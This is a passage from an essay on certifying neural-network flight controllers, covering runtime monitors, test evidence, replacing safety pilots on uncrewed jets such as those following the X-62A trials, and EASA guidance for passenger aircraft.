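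Several recommendations address failures described earlier. Whatever disables the controller should not also disable the monitor or the backup, which is a reason not to rely on a single airspeed probe for all three. Developers should list the ways the monitor itself could cause an accident and include them in the safety analysis of the whole aircraft. They should confirm that the conditions they assumed during design match those in which the aircraft will fly. Brat and Pai also accept more false alarms from a monitor that guards against a severe danger than from one that guards against a mild danger.

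The recommendations are preliminary and do not bind the FAA. They also do not cover some cases that matter for a fighter, such as systems with several layers of monitors, or complicated changes of flight mode that could defeat the monitor.

### Can a monitor stand in for evidence about the network?

Supporters of runtime assurance hold that if the monitor and backup work for any command, the network's inner workings do not matter for the hazards those two components cover. Rowanhill and colleagues base their case on this argument.

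Brat and Pai would keep every assurance obligation on the network, and they treat evidence about the network as a second line of defense. They also note that even the more permissive ASTM standard warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poorly designed function. Nobody could tell whether a function was poorly designed without some standard for it.

Engineers can gather some evidence about a network directly. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, describes tests of a learned controller that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded every time in normal conditions, 90 percent of the time with a new type of obstacle, and 55 percent of the time in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, the success rate in heavy wind rose to 95 percent. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that mathematical proof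 methods can check a network's stability and robustness for some of EASA's objectives. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains how to organize such evidence into a safety argument, using a small wheeled vehicle as an example.

A 95 percent success rate is far too low to justify flying without a monitor, but the improvement is still useful. Suppose every failure in heavy wind requires the monitor to act, and the protection fails once in 10,000 times. Retraining then cuts accidents from 4.5 to 0.5 per 100,000 flights in heavy wind. But the wind may also make the recovery harder. If the protection then fails once in 1,000 times, the figures become 45 and 5. A team that knew only the monitor's average performance would miss this. Testing the network in wind would help the team identify the conditions in which to check the monitor.

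ARP4754, the civil standard for assigning levels to the parts of an aircraft system, already lets two independent functions share the protection against a catastrophic failure. If one is Level A, the other can be as low as Level C. A network behind an independent Level A monitor might therefore stay within the maximum level that the new joint standard allows. The regulator would have to agree that the two are independent, and EASA does not lower the level of a machine-learning component just because it is part of a larger system. The benefit is also modest, since Level C has only nine fewer objectives than Level A.

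For hazards a monitor can measure, such as altitude or load factor, I think a proved monitor can replace most of the evidence about the network, as long as the team tracks how often the network needs stopping. It cannot replace that evidence for hazards without a measurable limit. The safety pilot covers those hazards on the X-62A, so an aircraft without a safety pilot needs more evidence about the network itself, even if its monitor is just as good.

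### What the test aircraft had that others lack

DARPA plans to use the VENOM F-16s to test several agents at once and expects the results to help programs such as Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Those aircraft will fly without the safety pilots who made the tests acceptable. A certified airliner has pilots, but their job is to fly passengers rather than supervise an experiment.

| On the test aircraft | What an uncrewed combat aircraft needs instead | What a certified transport needs instead |
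|---|---|---|
| A safety pilot who expects trouble | Monitors for more hazards, a remote operator, and a plan for losing the radio link | Warnings and recovery time suited to ordinary airline crews |
| Reserved airspace and a briefed opponent | Sensors to detect other aircraft, and a way to stay clear of people on the ground | Evidence for ordinary traffic, weather and airports |
| The F-16's original flight controls | Flight-critical software from the manufacturer, assured for that airframe | Certified flight controls that work without the learned function |
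| Engineers who review every flight | Recorded data and a rule for grounding a bad version | Monitoring across the whole fleet, with the power to withdraw a version |

An agent's record does not transfer easily to another aircraft either. An agent trained on an F-16 has learned how fast an F-16 turns and accelerates. A smaller jet with a different wing needs a retrained network and a new aircraft model for its monitor, so testers have to measure again how often the network needs stopping and how likely the protection is to fail.

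### Replacing the safety pilot on an uncrewed aircraft

In an earlier example, the safety pilot missed one in ten of the dangers that got past the automatic protection. Without the pilot, those dangers would cause ten times as many accidents unless something else caught them.

A remote operator can catch some of them, but more slowly. A signal relayed through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, so the operator sees the aircraft a quarter of a second late, and a command takes just as long to reach it. At the closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour in the X-62A's dogfights, the two aircraft get 880 feet closer during that half second, not counting the operator's reaction time. The link may also fail.

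NASA tested an onboard replacement for some of the pilot's decisions on a small drone with eight rotors. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe a system that watches for several dangers and orders the autopilot to respond:

| Danger | Response |
|---|---|
| Less than 200 seconds of battery left, or satellite navigation lost | Land immediately |
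| Radio link lost | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover |

If several dangers arise at once, the system selects the most urgent response. A separate check confirms that the autopilot can carry it out, since it can't, for example, fly to a landing point without working navigation. The system also estimates how many people are below, so the same fault can lead to a different response over a crowd than over an empty field.

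In the first 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, it issued commands. This sequence is sensible for any new monitor because the team can find false alarms before they move the aircraft. The autopilot had no formal assurance, but it was a commercial product rather than a learned controller. The buildings and crowds were virtual.

The system still relied on a remote pilot. When the drone came near an obstacle, the system ordered it to hover so that the pilot could take over, and after each response the pilot flew the drone past the hazard and restarted the mission. A jet can't hover, so it would have to wait in a holding pattern, which at 200 meters per second and 45 degrees of bank is more than 8 kilometers across.

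Keeping a failed aircraft away from people is also harder with a jet. NASA's drone continuously predicted where it would fall if it lost all power. From a height of 120 meters and a speed of 15 meters per second, it would land about 74 meters ahead, ignoring air resistance. A jet that glides 8 kilometers for every kilometer of height could travel 48 kilometers from an altitude of 6 kilometers. Test ranges therefore often require a flight termination system, which brings the aircraft down before it can leave the range.

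A termination system adds the risk of destroying the aircraft by mistake, whereas a safety pilot who disengages an agent by mistake loses only a test point. In March 1999, a prototype of the Global Hawk, an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft, crashed in California after receiving a termination signal that another test range had sent while checking its equipment.

The fallback controls also need new evidence. The X-62A reverts to control laws that pilots have relied on for decades. A new uncrewed aircraft would revert to its manufacturer's flight control software, which may be well designed but has flown few hours. Both the learned controller and its fallback are new, so a test team can't assume the fallback will work just because it contains no neural network.

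### Carrying passengers

Airline pilots cannot simply take over the safety pilot's role. They are not briefed on each maneuver, and may have gone years without seeing the learned function fail. EASA says that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and asks whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal situations.

This assumption has already failed with conventional software. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter such commands. A developer who names the crew as the backup for a learned controller would need to measure how long ordinary crews take to respond, including when they are busy with something else.

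The guidance that applies also depends on how much humans are involved. EASA places systems that act automatically under human oversight at Level 2 of its AI scale, and those that operate with little or no human intervention at Level 3. If the X-62A's agent were a civil system, it would probably be at Level 2 while a safety pilot watched it. The same agent, with unchanged weights, would be at Level 3 in an aircraft without a pilot. EASA began to address Level 3 in its guidance only in June 2026.

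A learned controller with authority over an airliner's control surfaces goes well beyond the early civil approvals, which are for functions that leave the pilot in charge. Its developer could retrain it overnight, but an airline could not install the new version until the regulator had accepted it or approved that kind of change in advance. Under EASA's current guidance, even moving an unchanged network to a different onboard computer calls for an analysis of which evidence the developer has to redo.
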